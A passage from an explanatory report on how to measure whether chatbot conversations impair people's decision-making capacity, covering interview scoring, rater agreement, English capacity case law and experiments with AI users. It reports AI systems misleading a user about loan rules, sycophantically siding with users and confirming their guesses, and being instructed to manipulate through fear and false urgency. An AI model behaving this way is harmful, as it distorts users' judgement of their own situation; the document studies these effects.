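| Reasoning 1 | "Birch saves me £240, and I've put a month's payment aside in case my pay is late." | 2 | "Birch is £10 a month cheaper." | 2 |
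| Reasoning 2 | "I'd have to put off my driving lessons." | 2 | "Late payments go on your credit record." | 1 |
| Choice | Birch, then Birch | 2 | Birch, then Birch | 2 |

Ana scores 6 out of 6 for understanding, 4 out of 4 each for appreciation and reasoning, and 2 out of 2 for her choice. Ben scores 3, 1, 3 and 2, in the same order. They chose the same loan, so a study that counted only choices would have found no difference between them.

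Ben's answer about late payments earns 1 point because he gets Alder's fee right and Birch's rule wrong. The chatbot misled him, but he had just heard the correct rule in the disclosure. The interviewer then corrected him again, and he still ignored the rule when answering the next question, so a lack of information is less likely to be the whole problem.

His first answer on appreciation gets 0 because he denies a risk and then immediately gives evidence that he runs it. Under the early MacArthur rule he might have received full marks, since he isn't deluded. His answer about what would change his mind earns 1 point because he names something, though it has nothing to do with how he pays his bills. His comparison of the loans gets both points because he names a real difference between them, though a rater may be tempted to mark it down. He gets only 1 point for the credit record because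 the chatbot had already mentioned it.

Suppose the full interview has five questions with checkable answers. Ana is 80% sure on average and gets four right, so her overconfidence is zero. Ben is 90% sure on average and gets two right, so his is 50 percentage points. Five questions are far too few to judge one person's calibration, but researchers can average the results over a group.

When asked whose decision it was, Ben says it was entirely his own, although he has just cited the AI twice. His scores don't show that the AI impaired him, since he may have been just as sure of himself the day before he talked to it.

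### Scoring without knowing the condition

Ben's answers also reveal that he talked to an AI. A rater who suspects chatbots of confusing people might score him more harshly than a leaflet reader who said much the same thing. To prevent this, someone who isn't a rater can transcribe the recordings and replace "the AI" and "the leaflet" with "my source". Raters then score the transcripts in random order. For the question about a new consequence, another person checks the chat or leaflet and tells the raters only whether the consequence had come up. After scoring, the raters guess which group each participant was in. If the groups are equal in size and the raters guess correctly much more than half the time, the blinding has failed.

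Raters who work from transcripts can't hear hesitation or see a puzzled look, but their scores may still be close to those from video. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* compared scores from transcripts and videos of 40 clinical encounters and found an intraclass correlation of 0.83. Each transcript took 12 minutes to rate, while the videos ran for 73 minutes on average. That study scored how students handled children, so a capacity study would need its own comparison.

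Raters are likely to disagree most about reasoning. When a psychologist from outside the ACCT study rescored ten of its interviews, the correlation with the original scores was 0.90 for understanding and 0.89 for appreciation but only 0.68 for reasoning. The correlation also fell from 0.95 on the easiest case to 0.76 on the hardest. Ten interviews are very few, but the pattern suggests that harder interviews are harder to score consistently. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* advises researchers to fix the important points and the questions in advance to limit differences between raters. A manual with many sample answers, including awkward ones like Ben's, would also help.

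### When an AI model may score

A large study could produce hundreds of transcripts, and paying two people to score each one is expensive. MRCT Center's *Quality and Transparency* (2026) lists comprehension assessment among seven uses of language models in informed consent, so using a model to score the answers is an obvious next step.

Some evidence suggests that models can do comparable work. Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, had ten models rate transcripts of three simulated psychiatric interviews on 100 items each. The two best, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, matched an expert panel on 72% of the items. The 108 clinicians, most of them early in their careers, averaged 68% after watching videos of the interviews. The weakest model matched the panel on about half. Giving the models the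 official definitions of the items helped the best two slightly but lowered the average for all ten, so providing definitions may not improve a model's score.

The models also made different mistakes from the clinicians. Clinicians tended to decide whether a symptom was present when the experts thought there was too little information to tell, while GPT-5.1 was more likely to rate an item as impossible to assess. In a capacity interview, a model with this tendency might leave vague answers unscored, and those are often the ones that matter.

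Statistical tests can help researchers decide whether a model is good enough to replace a human rater. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes one for studies in which the same people rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to studies in which different people rate different items, as usually happens with a large pool of raters. The researcher repeatedly draws a random sample of the interviews, picks, say, three human scores for each, and measures how well the scores agree before and after replacing one of them with the model's score. If agreement is not meaningfully worse with the model's score, the test supports using the model. About 100 items are often enough.

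A model could pass this test and still bias a study of chatbot users. People who have just spent an hour with an AI may pick up its phrasing, and an AI rater might rate that phrasing as especially clear. Suppose the model gives chatbot users 0.3 points more than human raters do, but scores leaflet readers exactly as they do. Its overall agreement with human raters could look acceptable, even though the extra 0.3 points would cancel out a real impairment of the same size. Researchers should therefore compare the model's scores with human scores separately for each group and each ability.

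*Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) argues that AI could screen patients for incapacity but isn't ready to replace clinicians, because it can reproduce biases in its training data and nobody can see how it reached its answer. The paper also points out that people judge capacity so inconsistently that AI doesn't have to be very good to be useful. The case for an AI rater is stronger in research, where a wrong score doesn't take away anyone's right to decide. It would be reasonable to have a person and a model score every transcript separately, and a second person settle their disagreements.

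### Why 86% agreement can be poor

Suppose two raters each sort 100 interviews into passes and fails. (A study that compares average scores doesn't need a pass mark, but the same problem arises with any question that most people get right.)

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 80 | 7 | 87 |
| Rater A fails | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 86 of the 100 interviews. But each rater passes 87% of people, so they would often agree even if they passed people at random. Both would pass the same person 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7% of the time and both would fail the same person 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of the time, which makes 77.4% agreement by chance. Kappa is the share of the remaining agreement that they achieved:

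κ = (0.86 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774) ≈ 0.38

The low figure reflects a real problem. Both raters failed only six of the 20 people whom at least one of them failed. If the study is about who did badly, these ratings can't reliably identify those people.

Kappa also depends on how many people fail. If the raters had both passed 43 people and both failed 43, with the same 14 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 86% but kappa would be 0.72. Among healthy adults, who nearly all pass, kappa will tend to be low even when raters are careful, so researchers should report the whole table as well as kappa. For items scored 0, 1 or 2, a weighted kappa counts a two-point disagreement more heavily than a one-point disagreement.

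Moye and colleagues' results show the same effect. The ACCT and patients' own doctors agreed about capacity in 82% of 27 cases, with a kappa of 0.44. (The manual also mentions seven disagreements, which would make agreement 74%.) Agreement with a panel of three experienced clinicians was lower, at 75% of 12 cases, but kappa was slightly higher, at 0.50.

### Checks before first use

A new version needs several checks before anyone relies on its scores:

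1. Experts and ordinary borrowers review the disclosure and the questions.
2. About ten people think aloud as they answer, so that researchers can find questions that people misread.
3. A pilot shows whether healthy adults' scores are spread out enough on each ability.
4. At least two blinded raters score the same interviews, and researchers report their agreement separately for each ability.
5. Researchers write a second version with different loans, for studies that test people twice, and check that the two are equally difficult and rank people similarly. This may take several attempts. Across the ACCT's three cases, patients' scores correlated at an average of 0.70 for appreciation, 0.64 for understanding and 0.55 for reasoning.
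6. Researchers check that scores fall when they should, using a muddled disclosure for understanding. For appreciation, some participants could take a sham quiz that tells them they are exceptionally good with money, and learn the truth straight after the interview.
7. Researchers compare the scores with other tests. In the ACCT study, patients' understanding of the treatments correlated at 0.60 with a general test of mental function, while their scores on the distrust questions correlated with it at only 0.16 but fell as paranoia rose (−0.39). That suggests the two scales measure different things. In the loan interview, understanding should be related to reading and number skills, but not so closely that a maths test would do instead.
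8. Researchers publish the questions and the scoring manual before the main study starts, and don't change them once they have seen its results.

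## Deciding when to test: capacity that fluctuates

Even a carefully checked interview measures only how someone decides that day. In October 2018 an ambulance crew judged that a woman in her sixties with badly controlled diabetes had capacity to refuse to go to hospital, and left her at her care home. By the next day she was drowsy, barely responsive and unable to sit up, according to *Royal Borough of Greenwich v CDM* (Newton, 2019). The crew may have been right when they saw her, but they could not tell from one visit how she would be the next day.

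### Good days and bad days

The woman, whom the court called CDM, had a personality disorder and large swings in blood sugar. A psychiatrist told the court that the swings caused anything from mild cognitive problems to delirium, which is sudden confusion that tends to come and go. When her blood sugar was normal, she could understand the information she needed.

Capacity can also vary with the phase of a mental illness. Bipolar disorder involves episodes of depression and of mania, an abnormally elated or driven state. *Capacity to Consent in Healthcare* (Morena, Lippi and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which inpatients with a manic or milder "hypomanic" episode scored lower than outpatients on understanding, reasoning and expressing a choice, though not on appreciation. The study compared different people, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A 2020 review, *The capacity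 of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder individuals to make autonomous decisions*, provides more direct evidence, since it found that inpatients regained capacity after treatment.

In dementia, capacity can change within a day. Attention and memory fluctuate in all forms of the disease, and some people become confused towards evening, which clinicians call sundowning. *Evaluation of decision-making capacity in patients with dementia* (Poppe, Elger and colleagues, 2020) advises doctors to ask the family when and where the patient is at their best, and to go through the consent process at least twice before anyone makes a final decision. One doctor interviewed for the paper had a patient with mild dementia who forgot the risks and benefits of chemotherapy after every appointment. Each time the doctor explained them again, she refused because she would lose her hair, so the doctor concluded that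 she had capacity.

If a decision can wait, clinicians may also postpone it until the person is likely to be able to make it, for example after they have slept or taken their medication, or when a trusted carer is with them.

Clinicians assess patients at their best moment to give them every chance to keep the right to decide. A researcher who did the same with chatbot users would tend to miss any impairment. The man who stopped his anticoagulant did so the morning after an evening conversation with the chatbot, so his abilities mattered that morning. If he had slept badly, an interview three days later, when he was rested, might have found nothing wrong.

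### How many decisions is diabetes care?

English law ties capacity to "the material time", which is when the person needs to make the decision. This is simple enough to apply to a single operation, but harder for someone like CDM, who had to decide several times a day what to eat, whether to let a nurse test her blood and whether to accept insulin.

Two judges counted her decisions differently. In 2018 Mr Justice Cohen treated them as many separate decisions and held that professionals had to judge her capacity each time one came up. 39 Essex Chambers' *RB Greenwich v CDM* comments that this was faithful to the Act but hard to apply, because the staff had no clear way to tell when she had capacity. Cohen's guide was that she had capacity when her decisions were appropriate and lacked it when they were "manifestly inappropriate". That comes close to judging capacity by the choice made, which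 the Act is meant to rule out. It is also bad measurement, because a capacity score based on someone's choice can't help to explain that choice.

When the case returned to court in 2019, a psychologist, Dr Alison Beck, argued in evidence that the decisions could not be separated, because whether CDM should eat a carrot depends on what she has already eaten and what she will eat later. Beck also asked whether someone who handled the small decisions well nine times out of ten should count as able to manage their diabetes. Mr Justice Newton accepted that CDM might sometimes have capacity for one of these "micro-decisions". But he held that managing diabetes was a single "macro-decision", that she lacked capacity to make it, and that the question of fluctuation therefore did not arise.

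The Official Solicitor, who represents people in court when they can't conduct their own case, had objected that this approach would take away decisions CDM could make. Her lawyers proposed a compromise with four groups of decisions: diet, blood tests, ordinary treatment and life-saving treatment. Newton rejected it on the evidence about CDM. He also declined to set a rule for other conditions, and suggested that each cancer treatment, for instance, would need separate consideration.

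### The longitudinal view

A few months later Sir Mark Hedley faced a similar problem in *Cheshire West and Chester Council v PWK*. The better-known *Cheshire West* case of 2014 is a separate one about deprivation of liberty, which the Supreme Court set aside in 2026, as 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) explains. PWK was a young man who might well have had capacity when relaxed but often lost it when anxious, and many things made him anxious. Hedley distinguished isolated decisions, such as making a will, from managing one's affairs, which is continuous and sometimes requires urgent decisions. A "snapshot" on a good day might show that someone could manage, but Hedley took what he called a longitudinal view and found that PWK lacked capacity.

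In *Fluctuating capacity, the “longitudinal approach” and practical dilemmas*, David Lock argues that Hedley's longitudinal approach departs from the Act. The law presumes that people have capacity, whereas Hedley acknowledged that his approach starts from incapacity. Lock also points out that nobody may decide for a person who can decide at that moment, even if they couldn't the day before. Carers who follow a longitudinal ruling will sometimes overrule a person who has capacity that day.

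Mrs Justice Lieven gave the main practical reply in a 2023 case about a woman known as PG. If the court told care workers to judge PG's capacity from moment to moment, the answer might depend on who was on duty and how much of an episode that person had seen. She thought this would leave PG unprotected and do little for her autonomy. Lock seems right about the wording of the Act, but his preferred alternatives have drawbacks too. One alternative is an order that sets out in advance when a person lacks capacity. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Fluctuating capacity* notes that such orders only really work for a single obvious event, such as giving birth, or where clear outside triggers cause the loss of capacity.

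Judges still choose between these approaches case by case. *Anticipating the reasonableness of responses*, from Mental Capacity Law and Policy, describes a 2025 ruling on AW, an 18-year-old who sometimes lost the ability to weigh information about her care when she was distressed. Mrs Justice Henke upheld her capacity and refused to make orders in advance, because the evidence did not show clearly enough when she would lose it. If AW had another crisis, the Act would protect carers who reasonably believed at the time that she lacked capacity.

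Each approach has a rough equivalent in research:

| Approach | Example | Equivalent in a study |
|---|---|---|
| Judge each decision as it comes up | CDM, 2018 | Test people at every decision |
| Treat the decisions as one | CDM, 2019; PWK; PG | Test on many days and give one overall result |
| Capacity except in a described state | *Wakefield v DN*, 2019, about a man who had "meltdowns" | Test people in and out of that state and report both |
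| Presume capacity and respond to crises | AW, 2025 | Test only when there are signs of trouble |

Lock's legal objection doesn't apply to a study, but it is still a useful warning that an overall result can hide the good days. Scores of 6, 6, 6 and 2 have the same average as four scores of 5.

### One purchase, or months of advice

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot which laptop to buy and orders one 20 minutes later. This is an isolated decision, and the time to test her is when she places the order.

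Even a single decision can have more than one material time. In *Lancashire County Council v BC & Anor* (Poole, 2026), the judge considered the case of a woman with autism and complex post-traumatic stress disorder who could understand and weigh everything relevant to having sex with her partner, but who might dissociate and lose that ability during it. He separated her choice of partner from her decision to have sex on a particular occasion and from her continuing consent. He found that the risk of losing capacity partway through did not make her unable to decide. He also thought the longitudinal view poorly suited to a decision about a particular occasion. The woman with the laptop decides once when she orders it and again, in effect, when she lets the deadline for returning it pass. If she was flustered when she ordered but clear-headed for the fortnight after, a low score on the first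 day would matter less.

Now suppose she has spent four months asking the chatbot what to eat, whether to answer her sister's messages and how to spend her wages. These decisions are more like CDM's, since the advice she follows on Tuesday builds on what she did on Monday. If she decides well on nine days out of ten, a single interview on a random day has a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Testing her on ten random days would catch at least one bad day about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), assuming one bad day doesn't make another more likely.

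The researcher also has to say what the continuing decision is. "Running her life" is too broad to test. Poole warned that a description can also be too narrow, and said it would not help to record that the woman in his case could decide whether a garden suited her dogs. Something like the four groups Newton rejected would probably work better in research than in court. A study could score decisions about money, health and family separately, so researchers could tell if the chatbot had affected only one of them.

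### A testing schedule

To study the effects of a single conversation, researchers could interview people before it, immediately after it, the next day, and again after two weeks without the AI. They would interview a comparison group, which would read a leaflet instead, at the same times. In the interview immediately afterwards, only some participants in each group would have their chatbot or leaflet available.

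The invented figures below show how much the chatbot group's average understanding score, out of 6, might differ from the leaflet group's. Random assignment should make the groups about equal beforehand.

| Pattern | Straight after, with the aid | Straight after, without it | Next day, without it | Two weeks later, without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing state | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lasting change | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
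| Dependence on the AI | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1, or 0 if people relearn |

A temporary impairment would matter most for decisions people make on the spot, and it might justify simple advice, such as sleeping on a decision after a long chat. A lasting impairment would be more worrying, though two weeks is too short to show that it is permanent. Tests at these intervals would miss harm that takes months to build up, as when a user's delusions escalate over a very long conversation.

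Dependence has a close parallel in *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS & Anor* (Cobb, 2025). The case concerned a 31-year-old woman with a mild intellectual disability who had lived with round-the-clock support and restrictions. In June 2023 the court found that she had capacity in most areas of her life. After the restrictions ended, her decisions quickly deteriorated, and within eight days a social worker again doubted her capacity. Mr Justice Cobb later concluded that the support had made her seem more capable than she was and may have contributed to a "false positive". Her lawyers argued that she had capacity as long as the support was in place. Cobb replied that someone who can decide only inside a compulsory system of support and restrictions is not deciding for herself. The parallel is imperfect because nobody forces people to use a chatbot.

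Taking the AI away can upset people. A psychiatrist thought Stitch found the burden of making her own decisions "overwhelming" after June 2023 and decided less well as a result. If people who have relied on a chatbot for months score badly on their first day without it, the cause may be distress at losing it rather than a lack of ability. This is a reason to test them again after two weeks and to ask whether they really stopped using it.

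Testing people over several weeks also raises a question of consent. Russell, Shepherd and colleagues (2023) say in *Complex and alternate consent pathways in clinical trials* that when capacity may fluctuate, researchers need to seek consent each time they collect data, and should plan for what happens if someone loses capacity. Most chatbot users will have no trouble consenting to another interview, but researchers who suspect that a conversation impairs people's decisions can't assume that it doesn't affect their decision to stay in the study.

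### Other reasons for scores to change

An hour of concentrated reading tires most people, whether a person or a chatbot wrote the text. If the chatbot group talks for an hour and the other group reads a leaflet for ten minutes, the chatbot group may do worse on the test only because they are more tired. Giving both groups an hour would remove this difference. But if chatbots keep people up late in ordinary use, tiredness is one way they cause harm, and matching the times would hide it. Researchers could match the times to study the effect of what the chatbot wrote, and let people use it for as long as they normally would to study the overall effect of using one.

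Mood and time of day are easier to deal with. Someone who chats at 10 p.m. and has an interview at 10 a.m. might improve overnight for reasons unrelated to being away from the chatbot. Interviewing both groups at the same hours should prevent this from biasing the comparison. Sleep, alcohol and mood are also worth recording at every session. In PG's case the judge could not separate the effects of alcohol from those of her impairment, and a researcher who hadn't asked about drinking would be even less able to do so.

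Practice is a harder problem. After years of assessments, Stitch had learned to use words such as "vulnerability" and "risk" in the right places, but when one social worker asked her to explain why she was vulnerable, she couldn't. Cobb thought an assessment she had not recognised as one might in some respects be more reliable. He also advised checking what she told assessors against other evidence of how she managed. Chatbot users could have a similar advantage at their first interview if the chatbot has given them the vocabulary, so interviewers should ask people to explain any term they rely on.

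Practice can also lower scores. The depressed women who took the MacCAT-CR twice seemed to give shorter answers the second time. In the loan interview, the interviewer corrects wrong answers, so anyone who retakes it has already been told the right ones.

Using different loans in each interview would reduce the effect of practice, but capacity is specific to a decision. If the chatbot recommended the Birch loan, an interview the next day about two other loans would not test the decision the conversation was about. A better design is to interview each participant only once after the conversation, at a time chosen at random from immediately afterwards, the next day or two weeks later. The interview before the conversation could use different loans. This design needs more participants, and it shows how the group changes over time but not how any one person does.

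Chance can also look like recovery. If researchers retest only the people who scored lowest straight after the chat, their average will probably rise even if the chatbot had no effect, because some of them will have had an unlucky day. If scores on two occasions correlate at 0.8, people who were two standard deviations below average the first time will on average be only 1.6 below the second time. Researchers can avoid this mistake by retesting a random selection.

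### How far one person's score must move

An individual's score also fluctuates for no identifiable reason. A reliable-change calculation gives the smallest change that is unlikely to be due to this fluctuation alone. It uses the test-retest reliability (r), which is the correlation between people's first and second scores when nothing in particular has happened to them between tests, and the standard deviation (SD), which measures how spread out people's scores are.

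The typical error in one score is SD × √(1 − r). If r is 0.8, that comes to 0.45 SD. A change involves two scores, each with its own error, so the typical error in a change is √2 times as large, or 0.63 SD. About 95% of chance changes fall within 1.96 times that figure:

1.96 × √2 × √(1 − 0.8) × SD ≈ 1.24 SD

One person's score therefore has to rise or fall by about 1.24 standard deviations before a researcher can be fairly confident that something other than chance has changed it. With a less reliable test, it has to move further:

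| Test-retest reliability | Change needed in one person's score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.88 SD |
| 0.8 | 1.24 SD |
| 0.7 | 1.52 SD |
| 0.5 | 1.96 SD |

Suppose that scores for understanding in the loan interview have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. At a reliability of 0.8, the threshold for a reliable change is 1.86 points. Scores are whole numbers, so only a drop of at least 2 of the 6 points would count, and a drop from 5 to 4 after an evening with a chatbot could be measurement error. The depressed women's reasoning scores on the MacCAT-CR were so unstable that almost no change in one woman's score would be convincing.

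The reliability figure should come from people retested after about the same interval as in the study. Over two weeks, it will reflect real fluctuations in people's abilities as well as scoring errors. That makes the threshold stricter, which is appropriate because the researcher wants to know whether the chatbot changed someone by more than their ordinary good and bad days would.

Scores also need correcting for practice. If people who only read the leaflet improve by 0.3 SD on average at their second interview, a chatbot user whose score falls by 1 SD is 1.3 SD below what practice alone would predict. That corrected fall is just over the threshold, although the raw fall is not. Even if the chatbot had no effect, about 25 in 1,000 users would show a fall beyond the threshold by chance.

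Change is much easier to measure in a group's average than in one person, because individual errors tend to cancel out. With 100 people, the threshold from measurement error shrinks to a tenth of what it is for one person, about 0.12 SD. It will be somewhat higher in practice, since a chatbot won't affect everyone equally. Comparing two groups takes more people because each average has its own error.

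For one person, such as the man with the tablets, one interview before his evening with the chatbot and one after would detect only a large change. Four interviews before and four after would halve the smallest detectable change to 0.62 SD if their errors were independent, but he would probably have memorized the answers by the eighth.

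## What experiments with AI users have measured

Most experiments with AI users compare the averages of large groups. A few of the experiments below measured something close to one of the four abilities, and the rest measured beliefs, feelings or choices.

### Ten medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful test so far of what people take away from a medical conversation with a chatbot. The researchers gave each of 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten scenarios written by doctors. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants imagined being the patient and chose the healthcare service they needed, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. They also explained their choice, naming every medical condition they thought relevant.

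The researchers randomly assigned people to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most people in the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's.

| | Models alone | People using the models | People using their own sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | A little under half |
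| Chose the right service | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | About the same |

Compared with people's usual sources, the conversations made them worse at naming what might be wrong and made no detectable difference to where they would go for help.

The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, yet only about a third of users went on to list one. This gap may partly reflect the difficulty of picking out the correct suggestions, rather than a fall in understanding. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that users listed, 39% were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Many users had also left out important symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information.

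Bean and colleagues also gave no disclosure before asking their questions, so a low score could mean that people lacked the right information rather than the ability to understand it. They kept both questions available throughout the chat, so the AI users could consult the AI while answering, but they still did worse than the web searchers.

We learn less from the study about the other abilities. Participants in every group tended to underestimate how urgent their situation was. In a real patient that might be a failure of appreciation, but none of these participants actually had the headache. In The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), Ethan Goh of Stanford University similarly cautioned that people might talk to a chatbot differently about their own health. As for reasoning, one participant justified a choice by writing that "the AI seemed pretty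 confident". That answer would score 1 point out of 2 in the loan interview, but Bean and colleagues scored only the conditions that people named.

### Would newer models help?

The researchers collected these data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that it had phased out its model from the study and that its current models are significantly better at answering health questions.

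The models' scores barely predicted how well their users did, so better answers may help users less than one would hope. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a scenario's conditions, while fewer than 20% of its users handled the scenario correctly. The researchers also had AI models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

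A search found no repeat of the experiment with newer models. The closest study is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026). Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of Google's Fitbit app described their own symptoms to one of five versions of an AI agent. One version let the user guide the conversation, as most chatbots do. The other four asked for more information before settling on a diagnosis, and were about 28% more accurate on average. An AI that asks questions might therefore prevent some of the failures that Bean and colleagues saw. But Breda and colleagues scored only the AI's diagnoses, not how well users understood them.

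Other recent tests did not involve users. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested the product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, on 60 written cases. The product's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such results depend partly on how researchers set up the test.

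### Chatbots that explain a procedure

Conversations with AI can also improve understanding. *Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI*, a systematic review, describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues about coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. Some patients went through the usual consent process with a doctor, and others asked GPT-3 their questions. The two groups were about equally satisfied, but the patients who used the AI understood the risks significantly better. Capacity instruments test a similar kind of understanding.

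The same review describes a study by Teasdale and colleagues in which laypeople and medical staff spent 15 to 20 minutes asking GPT-4 about an operation in a simulated consultation. Afterwards 71% felt well enough informed to decide, and 86% thought the information was clear. Both figures are self-ratings and don't measure how well participants understood the information.

Aydin's patients had an easier task than Bean's participants. They asked about one procedure whose name they already knew, and the AI only had to explain it. Bean's participants had to work out which symptoms mattered, describe them and choose among several suggestions. The man who stopped his anticoagulant has a task of intermediate difficulty, because he knows the drug's name but has to decide which symptoms and worries to mention.

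### Being in the right

Flattery seems more likely to affect appreciation than understanding, because it changes how people see their own situation. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. Readers had judged every writer to be in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side 51% of the time on average.

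Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In the first, 804 people imagined they had written one of these posts and read an AI reply that either endorsed the writer's behaviour or agreed with the forum's verdict. In the second, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or non-sycophantic. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were with the sycophantic AI.

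| | Someone else's conflict | Their own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How right they felt | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Sycophantic replies about people's own conflicts increased their conviction that they were right by 25% and reduced their willingness to repair the relationship by 10%. People also rated these replies 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use that AI again.

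Feeling in the right is not quite the same as failing in appreciation. In the first experiment, the researchers could compare participants' judgments with the forum's verdict, but participants knew the quarrel wasn't theirs. In the second, participants discussed real quarrels of their own, but the researchers had asked for ambiguous ones, so some of those who became more convinced they were right may have had good reason. An interviewer could have asked them what would change their minds.

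Neither experiment tested how people reasoned. The researchers counted how often the model's replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view, but they did not count this in users' own explanations. The sycophantic model mentioned both less often, which might well make its users' reasoning more one-sided.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret because every participant either read an AI's reply or talked to an AI, and in the first experiment the alternative reply told the writer they were wrong. The difference between the groups may come from flattery making people surer, criticism making them less sure, or both.

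### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a more informative comparison, a neutral model that set out several points of view without taking sides. In one experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic model did not make participants blame the other person more than a conversation with the neutral model did, or make them less likely to consider that person's perspective. Blaming someone is different from feeling in the right, so this doesn't contradict Cheng and colleagues, but it makes it more plausible that some of the effect they found came from pushback in the comparison group.

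In their three-week main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed a personal matter with it every other day. By the end, people with the sycophantic model were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral model (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7), although both groups spent about the same amount of time with others.

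Intellectual humility, roughly a willingness to accept that one might be wrong, was the measure closest to reasoning, and it differed by only 0.01 of a standard deviation between the sycophantic and neutral groups. People who used the sycophantic model were no more certain of their views than people who used the neutral one, though they were more certain than people whose model challenged them. They did report stronger intentions to act on the AI's advice. The models kept no memory between conversations, so a chatbot that keeps a memory of its user might have larger effects.

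In another of these experiments, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic model felt more strongly that they had already discussed their problem enough. This is a smaller finding, but it may matter more for the man with the tablets, because someone who feels that way may never mention his plan to his family or his doctor.

### Examples that fit the user's guess

Reasoning is easier to score when a problem has a right answer. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a classic puzzle in which the player sees the numbers 2, 4, 6 and has to guess the rule behind them. In this study, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. A player might first guess a narrower rule, such as "even numbers that go up by two".

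The 557 participants played three rounds with GPT-5.1. In each round, they saw a sequence, stated a guess and rated how likely it was to be right. The researchers varied how the AI chose the next sequence.

| How the AI behaved | Players who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random sequences of even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed sequences that contradicted the guess | 14.1% |
| Praised the player's thinking, with no instructions about sequences | 11.8% |
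| Showed sequences that fitted the guess | 8.4% |
| Behaved as GPT-5.1 normally does | 5.9% |

Without special instructions, the chatbot did about as badly as one that deliberately confirmed every guess. It also raised players' confidence by a similar amount.

Batista and Griffiths explain this without assuming that players reason badly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 sequences fit the true rule and that ten of those also fit the narrow one. A player thinks the two rules equally likely. The AI then shows 8, 10, 12, which has a 1 in 10 chance under the narrow rule and a 1 in 100 chance under the true one. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds on the narrow rule by ten, so the player should now be 91% sure of it, and 99% sure after a second such example. This would be correct if the AI had drawn its examples at random from the sequences that fit the true rule, but it chose them because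 they fitted the player's guess. A random example would have had a 90% chance of ruling out the narrow rule.

On average, such conversations teach people nothing. Let h be a possible rule, d₀ what the user knew beforehand and d₁ the AI's example. If users pick their guesses in proportion to how likely they think each rule is, then:

E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Individual users grow surer of whichever rule they guessed, but across many users the average belief in each rule stays the same.

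Some of the experimental results are less certain than the theory. Players shown sequences that fitted their guess did not do significantly worse than players shown sequences that contradicted it. Also, 16% of players in the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of those whose guesses the AI always confirmed, so the changes in confidence may not be strictly comparable.

The puzzle also doesn't ask players to weigh consequences or make a choice. A player who follows Bayes' rule to the wrong answer isn't impaired in the sense used here, because the reasoning is sound and only the selection of evidence is biased. The man with the tablets could also reason soundly to a wrong conclusion if the only stories a chatbot told him were true ones about people who bled on anticoagulants.

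### Nine experiments on manipulation

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments comparing a slanted conversation with Gemini 3 Pro to slanted information cards. They instructed one version of the AI to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or false urgency. They gave the other version a side to argue for and told it not to deceive anyone, but did not instruct it to manipulate.

Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, then had a chance to act on it. In the health experiments, they compared two invented supplements for a problem such as poor sleep, one more effective and the other with a lower risk of side effects. Afterwards, they could give up part of their payment for a trial supply.

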